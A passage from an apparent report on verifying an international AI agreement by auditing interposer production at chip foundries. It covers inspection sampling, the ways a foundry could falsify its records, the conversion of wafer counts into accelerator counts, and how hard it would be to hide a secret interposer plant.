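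Baker argues that detailed declarations are useful even when a government intends to lie, because they force it to tell a more elaborate lie. He cites Syria, which bought large quantities of barite, a dense mineral, and told the IAEA it was for shielding radiotherapy rooms in hospitals. The shipping papers gave its use as acid filtration, and the IAEA concluded that Syria had very likely tried to build a secret reactor. An interposer foundry that under-reported its output would similarly have to adjust its lot histories, exposure counts, blank deliveries and shipping papers to agree with one another.

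Scher and Thiergart assume opponents prepared to spend billions of dollars on evading an agreement, and such a state could still order a foundry, a mask maker and a packager to keep matching false records. Matching records are therefore weaker evidence where one government controls all the companies that hold them, and physical checks matter more there.

### How many lots to check

Inspectors could not examine every wafer, but checking a random sample of lots thoroughly would be enough. For each lot, they would open the box, count the wafers, read their serial numbers, measure an interposer, use a microscope to compare its pattern with the declared masks, and trace the lot through the factory software.

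If the foundry has misdeclared 5% of its lots, a random sample of 59 lots has about a 95% chance of including at least one misdeclared lot. The chance that all 59 are correctly declared is 0.95^59, or 4.8%. The sample required for the same chance of detection grows quickly as the misdeclared share shrinks.

| Share of lots misdeclared | Lots to check for a 95% chance of meeting one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
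| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |

These figures assume a very large number of lots. The example plant starts only 120 a month, and if it misdeclared six of them, inspectors would need to check 47 that month. They could get nearly the same assurance by checking about 58 of the year's 1,440 lots. Annual sampling requires far fewer checks, but cheating could go undetected for longer. As a compromise, inspectors could check 20 lots a quarter, for a 64% chance of finding a misdeclared lot in any one quarter and 98% over a year, if the foundry kept cheating at the same rate.

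The calculation also assumes that inspectors recognise a misdeclared lot whenever they open one. If they recognised only four out of five, they would have to open 74 lots instead of 59. The visits also have to be unpredictable. Baker notes that nuclear inspectors combine random sampling with short-notice visits, so that nobody can prepare the right items in advance. In countries that have accepted the IAEA's strongest inspection rules, some visits come with two hours' notice or less.

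At 1%, the foundry could hide 360 wafers a year, enough for 7,560 interposers. Sampling therefore detects large frauds well but small ones poorly. The wafer balance is better suited to small frauds, because even a single missing wafer shows up in it.

Sampling from the declaration cannot find wafers that the foundry left out of it. Suppose the plant made 3,600 wafers but recorded only 3,000, all of them accurately. Inspectors could check all 120 recorded lots and find nothing wrong, because the other 24 lots were not recorded.

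Financial auditors face the same problem when they check a warehouse. They look for a sample of recorded items on the shelves, then check that a sample of items from the shelves appears in the books. Inspectors at a foundry could likewise choose boxes at random from its storage racks and machines and look up each one in the records. If one box in six were missing from the records, as in the example, a random sample of 17 boxes would have a 95% chance of including at least one unrecorded box.

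This works only for wafers still in the plant, and only if inspectors can choose any box there. Many chip plants store boxes in automated racks that staff search by computer. Inspectors would have to pick rack positions themselves, since a list from the plant's computer could leave out the boxes they were looking for. Neither method would find a wafer in another building.

### False declarations and the traces they leave

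The simplest way for a foundry to cheat is to mislabel its product. It could declare an accelerator interposer as a part for a network switch, and the pattern on the wafer might not reveal this, because some switch chips also use HBM. The packager's records would, since they show which processor dies were mounted on the interposer. The foundry could also declare interposers as something outside the agreement, such as silicon capacitors. Catching this would require the random sample to cover every product at the plant with deep vias or trenches. Powerchip, for example, would have to accept checks on the capacitors it makes for Intel.

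A foundry could also overstate its scrap. If the example plant really scrapped 3% of its wafers but claimed 8%, it could hide 150 wafers a month, carrying 3,150 interposers. Inspectors would notice that the scrap rate was higher than in earlier months or at similar plants, but new products often have high scrap rates, so a high rate alone would not prove anything. Lot histories would be better evidence if they showed wafers passing through machines after the step at which the foundry claimed to have scrapped them. The foundry would also need 150 wafers to put in the scrap store. It might use cheap, half-finished ones, so inspectors should check their serial numbers and look at a few under a microscope. Nuclear inspectors also look for dummy items, using weight and radiation sensors.

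A foundry could hide output more subtly by falsifying defect maps. It would ship all its wafers but mark some good interposers as faulty, and the packager would secretly use them. The packager would then have to attach processors at sites the map had ruled out, so inspectors who saw the wafer before it was cut up could compare the processors' positions with the map.

A foundry may have reason to misstate interposer area in either direction, depending on what the agreement counts. If the agreement limits total area, the foundry gains by understating the size of each interposer. If inspectors use area to work out how many interposers fit on a wafer, the foundry gains by overstating it, because larger interposers would mean fewer per wafer. Inspectors can easily detect either misstatement by measuring an interposer with a ruler. They can also check the declared size against the distance from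 one interposer to the next in the scanner's instructions, and against the packager's substrates, which have to fit the real interposers.

The last common lie is to claim that a line stood idle while it was running. Its machines would still use electricity, chemicals and copper. The work would also show up in machine logs, staff rosters and maintenance bills, since busy machines need servicing more often. But interposers share many machines with other products, so a plating machine with a full month of work may have spent it on image sensors. Inspectors would have to use lot histories to divide the machine's hours among products.

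Capacity that is truly idle also matters, because a plant that can make 6,000 wafers a month but makes 3,000 could double its output if its government left the agreement. Foundries should declare both capacity and output, and inspectors could check the declared capacity against the number and speed of the machines at the slowest production step.

### Protecting customers' designs

Chip designers would object to much of this. The pattern on an interposer shows how many processor dies and HBM stacks an accelerator will have, and the foundry may receive it months before the product launches. Competitors could infer sales from monthly wafer counts, and how well a foundry runs its process from its scrap rates. Foundries would be reluctant to give this information to any international body, especially if its inspectors came from a rival country.

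Ordinary procedures would provide some protection. The declaration could use code names for products and customers, with the verifying body keeping the key under stricter control. Inspectors could examine masks and lot histories at the plant without taking copies. The draft agreement has a similar rule for data centres, where inspectors reviewing a training run could not leave with storage devices or data. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* also suggests giving inspectors only the access they need to answer the question at hand.

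Baker describes how the United States and the Soviet Union handled inspections under START I, their 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. The host country escorted inspectors, controlled their travel, supplied some of their equipment and examined what they had brought. The inspectors could test the equipment against known standards to check that the hosts had not sabotaged it. In a chip plant, inspectors would probably have to use the foundry's own machines to open the sealed boxes and read serial numbers, because outside equipment could contaminate the clean room. They could test those machines by slipping in a few wafers whose serial numbers they already knew.

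Cryptography could reduce the disclosure further. At the end of each month, the foundry would add a random number to each lot record and run the result through a hash function, which turns any file into a short code that changes completely if anyone alters the file. The random number would prevent anyone from guessing the record's contents from its code. The foundry would then combine the codes in pairs, and those results in pairs, until one code remained, a structure called a Merkle tree, and would give inspectors only that final code. After inspectors had chosen their lots, the foundry would reveal those records, along with about 11 other codes for each lot if the tree covered a year's 1,440 lots. Inspectors could then recompute the final code and confirm that the foundry had not rewritten the records after learning which ones they wanted.

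If inspectors chose 59 records, the other 1,381 would stay secret. But the method shows only that a record has not changed since the foundry submitted it. A record that was false from the start would pass, so inspectors would still have to open the boxes.

Secrecy also limits how much the public could know. The verifying body could publish national totals without naming customers, but in a country with only one interposer foundry, the national total is that foundry's output. This would be true of GlobalFoundries if it remained the only American maker.

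### Nuclear and chemical inspections

Nuclear accounting is the obvious model, and it includes a precedent for monitoring the manufacture of parts. Under the 2015 agreement with Iran, as Baker describes it, the IAEA was to monitor where Iran made centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and where it stored spare ones. The methods included counting and numbering the items. Counting parts is closer to an interposer audit than weighing uranium is. But this was an exceptional arrangement for one country, with an expiry date, and the agreement later collapsed.

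The task would also be smaller than the IAEA's. Scher and colleagues note that the agency monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities, whereas ten to fifteen plants might be making interposers by 2028. They add that American regulators station two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant. Doing the same at each interposer plant would require 20 to 30 inspectors, plus specialists to analyse the records.

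Auditing a chip plant differs from inspecting a nuclear plant in several ways. Uranium and plutonium are rare and radioactive, so inspectors can detect them with instruments, and particles wiped from surfaces can show what a plant has been doing. Every chip plant contains silicon, copper and resin, and Baker finds no obvious equivalent of such sampling for AI.

Nuclear accounting concentrates on the material, which is the hardest part of a bomb to obtain. Designing and assembling a bomb is relatively simple once a country has the material, and the IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one weapon, so missing plutonium is an emergency in itself. Interposers are among the easier parts of an accelerator to make, and a country that had them would still need processor dies and HBM. A discrepancy in an interposer account is therefore a reason to examine the other accounts.

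Interposer designs also change quickly. An interposer made this year may not fit any product two years from now, so a stockpile of interposers loses value, unlike one of plutonium. Inspectors would have to update their knowledge with every new generation of accelerators.

Checking vehicles at the plant's gates would work less well for interposers than it did for missiles. Under the INF Treaty of 1987, which banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, inspectors could stay outside a former missile factory and check any vehicle large enough to carry a missile. They weighed some vehicles and X-rayed others. A finished interposer wafer weighs about 130 grams before thinning, so the 60 missing wafers in the example would weigh less than 8 kilograms and fit in the boot of a car. Scher and colleagues also point out that it is hard to tell from the outside what a chip does. It would also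 be hard to tell what a sealed box of wafers contains.

The chemical industry is a better comparison in one respect, because the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects ordinary commercial plants that make chemicals with both peaceful and military uses. According to *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, its inspectors take an initial tour, agree on a detailed plan, examine the plant and review its records. The OPCW sorts chemicals into three lists by risk, and the length and intensity of an inspection depend on the chemical's list.

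An interposer agreement could do the same. Plants making large interposers with pads for HBM would receive frequent visits and full audits. Those making other interposers or bridges would file declarations and receive occasional checks. Plants that had the right machines but made no interposers or bridges would only have to report their existence. Inspectors could then concentrate on accelerator work while keeping the burden light on, for example, UMC's production of radio-frequency parts.

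The chemical model has a weakness that a risk ranking does not solve. Chemical inspectors can sometimes prove a case from one sample, because analysis can identify a nerve agent and its presence in a commercial factory is evidence of a violation. An undeclared interposer is physically identical to a declared one, and only the records distinguish them, so an inspector has to show that the plant's figures are inconsistent.

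Either model would also need a legal basis for operating in Taiwan, where TSMC, UMC and Powerchip have plants and which many governments do not recognise as a state. Taiwan is not a party to the main nuclear treaty, but it lets the IAEA inspect its nuclear facilities under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for AI chips. It would have to be acceptable to China, which would sit on the body that approves short-notice inspections and could veto any of them.

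## Converting interposer wafers into numbers of accelerators

An audited declaration gives the verifying body a number of wafers, but an agreement that limits accelerators needs a number of accelerators. The conversion is a chain of multiplications:

accelerators = wafers × interposers per wafer × fabrication yield × assembly yield × share going to accelerators

Fabrication yield is the fraction of the foundry's finished interposers that work. Assembly yield is the fraction of packages that pass testing after the packager has attached the dies and added the substrate. The last factor excludes interposers used in products other than accelerators, such as network chips and server processors.

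The hypothetical plant starts 3,000 wafers a month and ships 59,850 interposers, of which about 46,600 work. If 97% of packages survive assembly and a tenth of the interposers go to network switches, the plant supplies about 40,700 accelerators a month.

Epoch AI uses a shorter version of this calculation in reverse to work out how many CoWoS wafers a known number of chips required. It divides the number of chips by the number of packages per wafer and by a single packaging yield. This works for wafers counted at the packaging line, but if applied to a foundry's wafer starts, it would ignore interposers that failed before reaching the packager.

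### Fitting rectangles on a round wafer

Engineers often estimate the number of dies on a wafer with a short formula, in which d is the wafer's diameter and A is the area of one die:

dies per wafer = πd²/4A − πd/√(2A)

The first term is the wafer's area divided by the die's area. The second term is the wafer's circumference divided by the diagonal of a square die, which is an estimate of how many dies the round edge cuts off.

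The formula works well for small dies. For a square die of 100 square millimetres on a 300-millimetre wafer, it gives 640 dies, and 648 fit in a simple grid. For a 43 by 58 millimetre interposer, the size of the test interposer that Hu and colleagues built, it gives 28.3 minus 13.3, or 15. But 20 fit, in six rows of two, four, four, four, four and two, with every corner more than 5 millimetres from the wafer's edge.

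The edge correction causes the error. It removes about a tenth of the dies at 100 square millimetres but nearly half of them at 2,500, so any inaccuracy in the correction matters much more at the larger size. At an area of d²/8, which is 11,250 square millimetres, the correction removes all the dies and the formula gives zero.

The table compares the formula with a drawn layout for the interposer sizes on TSMC's roadmap. It uses a reticle area of 830 square millimetres and assumes that all but the smallest interposer are square, because TSMC has not published their dimensions. The three larger sizes are moulded interposers.

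| Interposer | Area, mm² | Formula | Drawn layout | Wafers a month for a million packages a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 reticles | 2,494 | 15.0 | 20 | 4,200 |
| 5.5 reticles | 4,565 | 5.6 | 9 | 9,300 |
| 9.5 reticles | 7,885 | 1.5 | 5 | 16,700 |
| 14 reticles | 11,620 | −0.1 | 3 | 27,800 |

An inspector who used the formula for a 9.5-reticle package would miss about two-thirds of the output.

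*Investigation of gross die per wafer formulas* (De Vries, 2005) compares several formulas with exact counts and supplies coefficients that make them accurate enough for practical use. De Vries also found that the mean of a die's width and height captures the effect of its shape. For the 43 by 58 millimetre interposer, that mean is 50.5 millimetres, and a square of the same area has sides of 49.9 millimetres, so the interposer's shape explains almost none of the gap between 15 and 20.

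An inspector can count the interposers by looking at a wafer, or get the exact layout from the foundry's wafer map, without using a formula. AnySilicon, a website for chip buyers with a free calculator, recommends asking the foundry for the final number, because the foundry knows how much room the saw and the test structures take.

### A million packages a year

Suppose a designer wants a million accelerators a year, each on a full silicon interposer of 43 by 58 millimetres. At 20 interposers a wafer, that takes 50,000 wafers a year, or about 4,200 a month. The formula's figure of 15 interposers a wafer would raise that to 67,000 a year, or 5,600 a month. Neither estimate allows for losses. With the illustrative fabrication yield of 78% and an assembly yield of 97%, the 4,200 wafers a month becomes about 5,500.

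Suppose the designer switches to CoWoS-L and each package contains ten silicon bridges of 50 square millimetres. A wafer holds about 1,320 bridges of that size, so the foundry needs only 7,600 wafers a year, or about 630 a month. For the same number of accelerators, the silicon requirement falls by a factor of roughly seven to nine, depending on which figure is used for the full interposer. It falls because ten bridges have a fifth of the full interposer's area and small dies waste less of the wafer's edge.

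The number of bridges, ten, and their size are assumptions. Hu and colleagues put "more than 10" in their test package, so ten is probably a low estimate for a package with eight HBM stacks. Published measurements of a real accelerator would be better, but they are scarce. The public summary of TechInsights' teardown, *NVIDIA Blackwell B200 High Performance Interconnect and Packaging Analysis* (2025), confirms that the B200 uses a bridge-based version of CoWoS but does not give the number or size of the bridges.

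SemiAnalysis, covering a paper that Intel presented in 2026, describes an EMIB-T test package in which a bridge of 3 by 18 millimetres joins two dies. With bridges of that size, 54 square millimetres each, a million packages would need about 700 wafers a month. TSMC's bridges could easily be larger, because they may also carry capacitors. At 100 square millimetres each, the same number of packages would need 1,300 wafers a month.

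UMC is the only foundry to which an outsider can apply these numbers. If it reaches the 6,000 interposer wafers a month that the Taiwanese press has reported, it will make 72,000 a year, or 1.44 million interposers at 20 per wafer. With the same yields, that would give about 1.09 million packages, assuming every interposer is this size and is used for an accelerator. At 3,000 wafers a month, the total would be about 545,000.

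UMC's revenue could fit either capacity. Chen (2026), in *UMC raises capex to US$2B, eyes AI SiPh*, reported that the company expects about $300 million of AI-related revenue in 2026 and hopes for $1 billion a year within three years. If all of the $300 million came from interposers, 72,000 wafers would sell for about $4,200 each and 36,000 for about $8,300. The $8,300 price looks steep for an interposer wafer, since Epoch AI puts the price of CoWoS-S packaging at $12,000 a wafer. But UMC may include other products in its AI revenue, such as the bridges it makes for Intel, and then 36,000 wafers at a lower price would also fit.

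### Yields

Assembly yield depends heavily on the version of CoWoS and on how long the packager has been making it. Epoch AI assumes a yield of 95% to 99% for CoWoS-S, which is mature. CoWoS-L had a lower yield when Nvidia adopted it for Blackwell, but a mask change had solved the main problem by late 2024. In a separate study of the B200's production cost, Epoch AI assumed a yield between 65% and 95%.

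By May 2026, CoWoS yield had risen above 98%, according to *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands* (Chen, 2026). A wafer with room for ten packages would have produced six or seven good ones in Epoch AI's worst case, and would now produce almost ten. Applying a single yield to wafers from several years will therefore misstate the growth in the number of accelerators.

A verifier can learn the assembly yield only from the packager's test records. Counting HBM stacks does not reveal it, because the packager cannot recover the processor dies or the memory from a package that fails its test. Interposer use would therefore match HBM use whether 70% or 98% of the packages worked.

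For a full interposer, fabrication yield can matter more than assembly yield. At the illustrative defect rate, 78% of 2,500-square-millimetre interposers would work, compared with 94% at a quarter of that rate. Foundries rarely publish defect rates, so an outsider without the declared wafer maps has to guess the rate.

### Chips that are not accelerators

The first generation of CoWoS went mainly into large reprogrammable chips (FPGAs), as WikiChip notes, and network switches and server processors came later.

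The consultancy TechSearch International (2025) estimated that AI training and inference hardware accounted for 59% of revenue from assembling high-performance computing packages in 2024, and forecast 79% for 2028. Server and high-end network-switch packages make up the rest. The 59% is not a suitable estimate of AI's share of interposer wafers, because it measures revenue and AI packages cost more to assemble. The AI figure also includes the assembly of HBM stacks, and some of the server packages probably contain no interposer.

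Even Nvidia's CoWoS orders include products other than AI accelerators. SemiMedia's *Nvidia expected to take 60% of CoWoS wafer supply by 2026* (2025) summarises a Morgan Stanley note which expected Nvidia to need 595,000 CoWoS wafers in 2026. Amkor and ASE would process about 80,000 of them, for products including the Vera server processor and automotive chips. If none of those 80,000 wafers carried accelerators, a verifier who counted them as accelerator wafers would overstate Nvidia's accelerator output by about 15%.

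### Stock and delay

The formula gives the number of accelerators that a batch of wafers will eventually become, though they may not go on sale until months later. Epoch AI assumes that a package enters the CoWoS line about eight weeks before its maker sells it, with a plausible range of six to ten weeks. An interposer from a separate foundry enters production even earlier.

The delay matters because production is growing. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC's CoWoS capacity rose from about 39,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to about 66,000 a year later. At that pace, output grows by about 8% in eight weeks. A verifier who compared one month's packaging wafers with the same month's sales would find about 8% more wafers than the sales account for, and might suspect that some had been diverted.

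Some finished accelerators stay in a warehouse for much longer. Reuters reported that Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025. Epoch AI thinks Nvidia probably intended them for Chinese customers once exports were approved. In the spring of that year, American export restrictions left between 600,000 and 700,000 H20s, a version of the chip for China, unsold. Both batches used interposers, HBM and processor dies without appearing in Nvidia's sales. An agreement would have to count them as existing accelerators, so the packager's production record is a better basis for the count than sales.

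Interposers can also wait before assembly, but stock counts at the foundry and the packager would let the verifier leave those out.

### Packages and computing power

Nvidia's B200 and B300 are both Blackwell accelerators, and each is a single package. SemiAnalysis puts the B300's throughput in four-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format for running AI models, more than 50% above the B200's. A million B300s therefore provide at least as much of this computing power as 1.5 million B200s, with a third fewer packages.

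The word "GPU" is also ambiguous, since it can refer to a package or a processor die. SemiAnalysis reported that Nvidia would name its first Rubin rack NVL144, although the rack holds 72 packages, the same number as its Blackwell predecessor, NVL72. Nvidia had begun to count dies, and each package has two. A declaration of "144 GPUs" could therefore mean 144 packages or 72 unless the agreement defined the unit.

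The contents of future packages are often undecided until close to production. Nvidia's Rubin Ultra, due in 2027, was rumoured to have four processor dies and 16 HBM stacks. TrendForce's *NVIDIA’s Rubin Ultra Seen Sticking to Dual-Die Design on Packaging Constraints* (2026) relayed a report that foundries were still planning for two dies, with the number of processor wafers unchanged. A verifier who knew only the number of interposers couldn't tell whether a million packages would contain two million or four million processor dies.

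The gap between interposer counts and computing capacity will widen as designers stack dies on top of one another. TSMC claims that a package in 2029 will hold 48 times as many compute transistors as one in 2024. That comparison uses a weak 2024 baseline, but Tom's Hardware considers even a 24-fold rise in five years a breakthrough. At that lower figure, one 2029 package would hold as many compute transistors as 24 packages from 2024, and a count of interposers would not show the increase.

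A verifier can correct for this by multiplying the number of packages of each product by that product's performance relative to an H100, then adding up the results. The agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues already sets its threshold in H100 equivalents. The performance figures come from testing the accelerator or from its published specifications. The verifier can get the number of packages from interposer wafers, but only if the foundry or packager reports each product separately.

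### How Epoch AI estimated 2025

Epoch AI has tried a version of this conversion for the whole industry, without any declarations. It asked how much of the world's supply of three components went to Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, the four largest accelerator designers.

Epoch AI first estimated how many chips companies had sold. Nvidia and AMD publish their revenue, so it divided their accelerator revenue by estimated prices. Where company accounts were less detailed, it relied on analysts and other research. It then added chips that companies had made but not sold. Companies record inventory at manufacturing cost, so Epoch AI estimated that cost for each model and divided the value of Nvidia's inventory by it. This method gave 600,000 to 700,000 H20s for the inventory Nvidia wrote off in 2025, which agrees with independent reports.

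To convert chips into wafers, Epoch AI laid out each accelerator's processor dies and HBM stacks, allowing 11 by 11 millimetres per stack, then estimated the size of the interposer underneath and how many interposers would fit on a wafer. It divided the number of chips by the number of interposers per wafer and by the packaging yield to get the number of wafers used.

TSMC does not publish its packaging capacity, so Epoch AI relied on analysts' estimates for supply. It took estimates for the end of each year, such as 65,000 to 75,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, and interpolated linearly between them. After shifting the period back by eight weeks, it arrived at 580,000 to 625,000 CoWoS wafers for the accelerators of 2025. It then ran the calculation thousands of times with different plausible inputs to get a range for each result.

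Epoch AI first estimated that the four designers used over 90% of CoWoS capacity, over 90% of HBM by value, and about 12% of advanced logic. A later version, which treats stock and delays in more detail, gives about 87% of CoWoS, 90% of HBM and 10% of logic.

Other analysts get similar totals. Epoch AI estimates that AMD used about 55,000 CoWoS wafers in 2025, and JP Morgan estimates 52,000. Their estimates for Google differ more, at 81,000 and 96,000 respectively, but JP Morgan's figure covers all of Broadcom's orders and may include chips for other customers. The agreement is reassuring, but the analysts may share sources, and they all depend on unofficial estimates of TSMC's capacity.

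Epoch AI is fairly confident in its annual totals and less confident in its quarterly ones. In the first quarter of 2025, the four designers appear to have used 99% of CoWoS capacity, and some runs of the model put their use above the total supply, which is impossible. Their share fell to 83% in the second quarter. Part of that fall may be real, as TSMC added lines faster than designers could fill them, and part may come from the assumption that capacity grew linearly.

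### What analysts expected for 2026

Forecasts of the number of wafers Nvidia would need in 2026 rose with each report. In July 2025, Morgan Stanley forecast 595,000 wafers and 5.4 million chips. Later that year, just after Nvidia announced the Rubin CPX chip, Zuhair reported in *NVIDIA’s CoWoS Demand Is Expected to See a Massive Yearly Rise* that UBS expected 678,000 wafers and 7.4 million GPUs. Around the end of the year, Zuhair reported in *NVIDIA Alone Has TSMC’s Advanced Packaging Lines Booked for Several Years Ahead* that, according to DIGITIMES, Nvidia was booking 800,000 to 850,000 wafers.

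Morgan Stanley and UBS estimated demand, whereas bookings measure reserved capacity, and a customer worried about shortages may reserve more than it uses. Demand for accelerators also grew during those months, so the later, higher figures are probably also better forecasts.

Dividing each bank's chip figure by its wafer figure indicates the package size it assumed. Morgan Stanley's figures imply 9.1 chips per wafer and UBS's imply 10.9. Both fall between the 20 chips that fit on a wafer at a package size of three reticles and the nine that fit at 5.5 reticles, which is about right for a year in which Nvidia was moving to larger packages. Applying both ratios to the full range of wafer forecasts gives 5.4 million to 9.3 million Nvidia accelerators in 2026.

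Estimates of TSMC's capacity also rose. In June 2025 DIGITIMES projected 88,000 wafers a month for the end of 2026, partly because it expected Nvidia's growth to slow. Epoch AI later used 90,000 to 110,000. A year after the DIGITIMES forecast, TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026) cited institutional investors who expected 120,000 to 140,000, with another 50,000 to 60,000 at packaging contractors. 聯合新聞網 reported 130,000 in September 2026, also from institutional investors, so it may be the same estimate.

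If capacity rose in a straight line from 70,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, TSMC could process about 950,000 wafers in 2026 on the older forecast, or 1.2 million if capacity reached 130,000 a month by the end of 2026. At ten packages a wafer, the difference of 250,000 wafers is 2.5 million accelerators.

Comparing forecasts from different dates can also mislead. Nvidia's reported booking of 850,000 wafers would be about 90% of TSMC's output under the June 2025 projection, but about 70% if output were 1.2 million wafers. The report describes the booking only as more than half of TSMC's capacity, which fits either percentage.

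### How far declarations would narrow the range

The table applies the conversion formula to a foundry like UMC under three levels of disclosure. The yields and the share going to accelerators are illustrative guesses. The outsider doesn't know whether the interposers measure 2,500 square millimetres, which gives 20 per wafer, or 1,700, which gives about 30.

| | No declaration | Wafer starts only | Full declaration by product |
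|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers a year | 36,000 to 72,000 | 72,000 | 72,000 |
| Interposers per wafer | 20 to 30 | 20 to 30 | 20 |
| Fabrication yield | 70% to 95% | 70% to 95% | 78% |
| Assembly yield | 95% to 99% | 95% to 99% | 95% to 99% |
| Share going to accelerators | 50% to 100% | 50% to 100% | 100% |
| **Accelerators a year** | **0.24 to 2.03 million** | **0.48 to 2.03 million** | **1.07 to 1.11 million** |

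Without declarations, the highest estimate is more than eight times the lowest. If foundries declared just their wafer starts, that ratio would only halve. Most of the improvement comes from details they would be more reluctant to disclose: the size of each product, its defects and where it goes. The packager's test results would remove the last 4%.

For bridges, the verifier would also need to know how many each product contains. If an accelerator contained 14 bridges and the verifier assumed 10, it would overestimate the number of packages by 40%, even with an exact count of bridges.

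Declarations would cover only wafers that a plant has already processed, so they would settle disagreements about the past but not about forecasts. For example, UBS described its 2026 figure of 678,000 wafers for Nvidia as almost 40% above the 2025 figure, which implies that Nvidia used at least 484,000 in 2025. Epoch AI's estimate for 2025 is 377,000. At ten packages a wafer, the two differ by more than a million accelerators.

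They would also account for the remainder in Epoch AI's calculation, the 13% of 2025 CoWoS capacity (roughly 84,000 wafers) that it could not assign to the four designers. Some of that capacity probably stood idle, and some went to companies that Epoch AI does not track, such as Meta and Microsoft. At ten to 20 packages a wafer, it was enough for 0.8 million to 1.7 million accelerators.

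## How hard it would be to hide interposer production

An audit works only at a plant whose operator admits to making interposers, so a state that wanted accelerators outside an agreement could make the interposers at an undeclared plant. Its chances of avoiding detection depend mainly on whether it already has mature-node chip plants. A state with dozens of them could quietly switch one to interposers, but a state with none would have to build a plant or buy interposers from someone else.

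### What an ordinary mature fab is missing

A plant that makes 40- or 65-nanometre chips already carries out most of the steps in making an interposer, because it wires all its chips by the same damascene method and prints finer lines than an interposer needs.

The deep vias are less familiar, but UMC made them with its existing tools. A plant that makes image sensors, silicon capacitors or stacked memory may also already have suitable etching and plating equipment. Large interposers also require stitching or a large-field scanner.

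Interposers made in secret would be useless without a packaging line that was also secret. According to Tom's Hardware, attaching the dies, assembling the substrate and testing all need dedicated capacity, which a mature fab normally lacks. A state with its own packaging contractors could probably find some of that capacity.

GlobalFoundries expects to start volume production 15 to 21 months after signing its agreement with TSMC, which suggests how long a conversion takes. 聯合新聞網 reports that UMC and Powerchip are expanding partly by adjusting existing lines, which should be quicker. A new product then typically needs nearly a year to go from finished design to mass production, according to TrendForce's *Capacity Cuts and Surging Demand for AI Power ICs* (2026), though an interposer without transistors may need less.

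Inspectors could not find candidate plants simply by looking for old ones, because more advanced plants can make interposers too. GlobalFoundries will make TSMC's interposers at Malta, which Tom's Hardware's *Trailing-edge foundry roadmaps for GlobalFoundries, UMC, and SMIC* describes as the company's most advanced 300-millimetre site, with 12- and 22-nanometre chips among its products. Liang (2026), in *TSMC-GF deal moves mature nodes into AI packaging*, describes interposers, TSVs and trench capacitors as a large new market for mature-node capacity. As more foundries enter this market, a plant that buys deep etchers will look less unusual.

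### How little capacity a secret line would take

Making a million accelerators a year with full interposers would take 4,200 to 5,500 interposer wafers a month, depending on losses. That is 10% to 13% of the 44,000 wafers a month that VSMC expects to process in Singapore. If each accelerator instead used ten silicon bridges of about 50 square millimetres, it would take around 700 wafers a month, or under 2% of the plant's expected output. Bridges twice that size would take 3%.

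VSMC will be a large plant, however. OECD's *The chip landscape*, an analysis of a worldwide database of chip plants, gives the average capacity of a mature-logic plant as 47,000 eight-inch wafers a month, equal in area to about 21,000 twelve-inch wafers. The full-interposer line would take up about a quarter of a plant that size, so many more employees and customers would notice it than at VSMC.

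National totals are far bigger than the capacity of the two lines. The table gives each economy's capacity for mature logic, which the OECD defines as chips of 20 nanometres and above. The figures date from September 2025, and the OECD's eight-inch wafer counts are divided by 2.25 to give twelve-inch equivalents. For Singapore, the table instead uses 聯合新聞網's figure for the capacity of UMC's three working plant phases there.

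| Economy | Twelve-inch wafers a month | Share needed for a million accelerators a year, full interposers | Share needed, bridges |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 1.88 million | 0.3% | 0.04% |
| Taiwan | 1.10 million | 0.5% | 0.06% |
| Japan | 0.55 million | 1.0% | 0.13% |
| Singapore, UMC only | 0.07 million | 7.6% | 1.0% |

The first three capacities are too high for this purpose because they include eight-inch lines, whose wafers do not fit TSMC's packaging equipment, and because the OECD counts a plant's whole capacity as mature logic even when the plant mostly makes something else. Even if only a third of China's total were suitable, though, the full-interposer line would take less than 1% of that third. The OECD could not assign 375 plants to any type of chip, so some suitable capacity is missing from the table.

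Most of the new capacity is being built in China. The OECD counts 360,000 twelve-inch wafers a month of planned and unfinished mature-logic capacity there, about 65 times what the full-interposer line would need. TrendForce attributes nearly 70% of the worldwide expansion in twelve-inch mature capacity to Chinese foundries. The president of the trade association SEMI China expects China's share of capacity between 22 and 40 nanometres to rise from 37% in 2026 to 42% in 2028, according to The Indian Express' *AI boom accelerates China's chip industry growth as demand strains supply chain* (2026).

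A plant also needs spare capacity for the work. According to *China's foundries have won the mature-node argument, not the self-sufficiency one* (Hsiao, 2026), Chinese contract chipmakers showed in the first half of 2026 that they could run at full capacity and raise prices. In a full plant, a secret order displaces a paying customer's order, and that customer may ask why its wafers are late. But even a busy plant can have enough room. UMC's Singapore plants run at over 90% of capacity, which could leave up to 7,000 wafers a month of it unused, more than the full-interposer line would need.

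### Signs of a new plant

VSMC's new plant gives an idea of how long construction is visible before production starts. The company broke ground in December 2024, made its first 40-nanometre chips in June 2026 and opened the plant that September, after about 22 months, according to UDN's *世界先進跨入12吋時代 VSMC新加坡新廠啟用、首期產能全數被包下*. About 200 machines were in trial operation by then, and volume production was due in early 2027. VSMC had $7.8 billion, technology from TSMC and customers waiting for the output, so a secret project would probably take longer.

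Satellite images would show a new plant being built. Market analysts already use them this way, and Yole Group's *Status of the Semiconductor Foundry Industry 2026* (2026) used them to assess plants still under construction. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), a survey of what governments would need in order to stop AI development, recommends watching for new plants that could make advanced AI chips. The images don't show what a plant will make, but they would give a verifier more than a year to ask and to request a visit before the machines arrived.

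A state with no chip plants would find it very hard to hide one. An eighth of VSMC's capacity would be enough for the full-interposer line, and an eighth of VSMC's cost is about $1 billion. A small plant costs more per wafer, though an interposer plant could leave out the machines that form transistors. The state would have to import nearly all the equipment, and the exporting countries would have records of it. It would also have to recruit experienced engineers abroad.

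Even some governments with chip plants in their territory could not hide interposer production alone. The OECD notes that foreign companies built most of the chipmaking capacity in Singapore and Malaysia. A government there would need a foreign owner to cooperate, and that owner's home government might be a party to the agreement.

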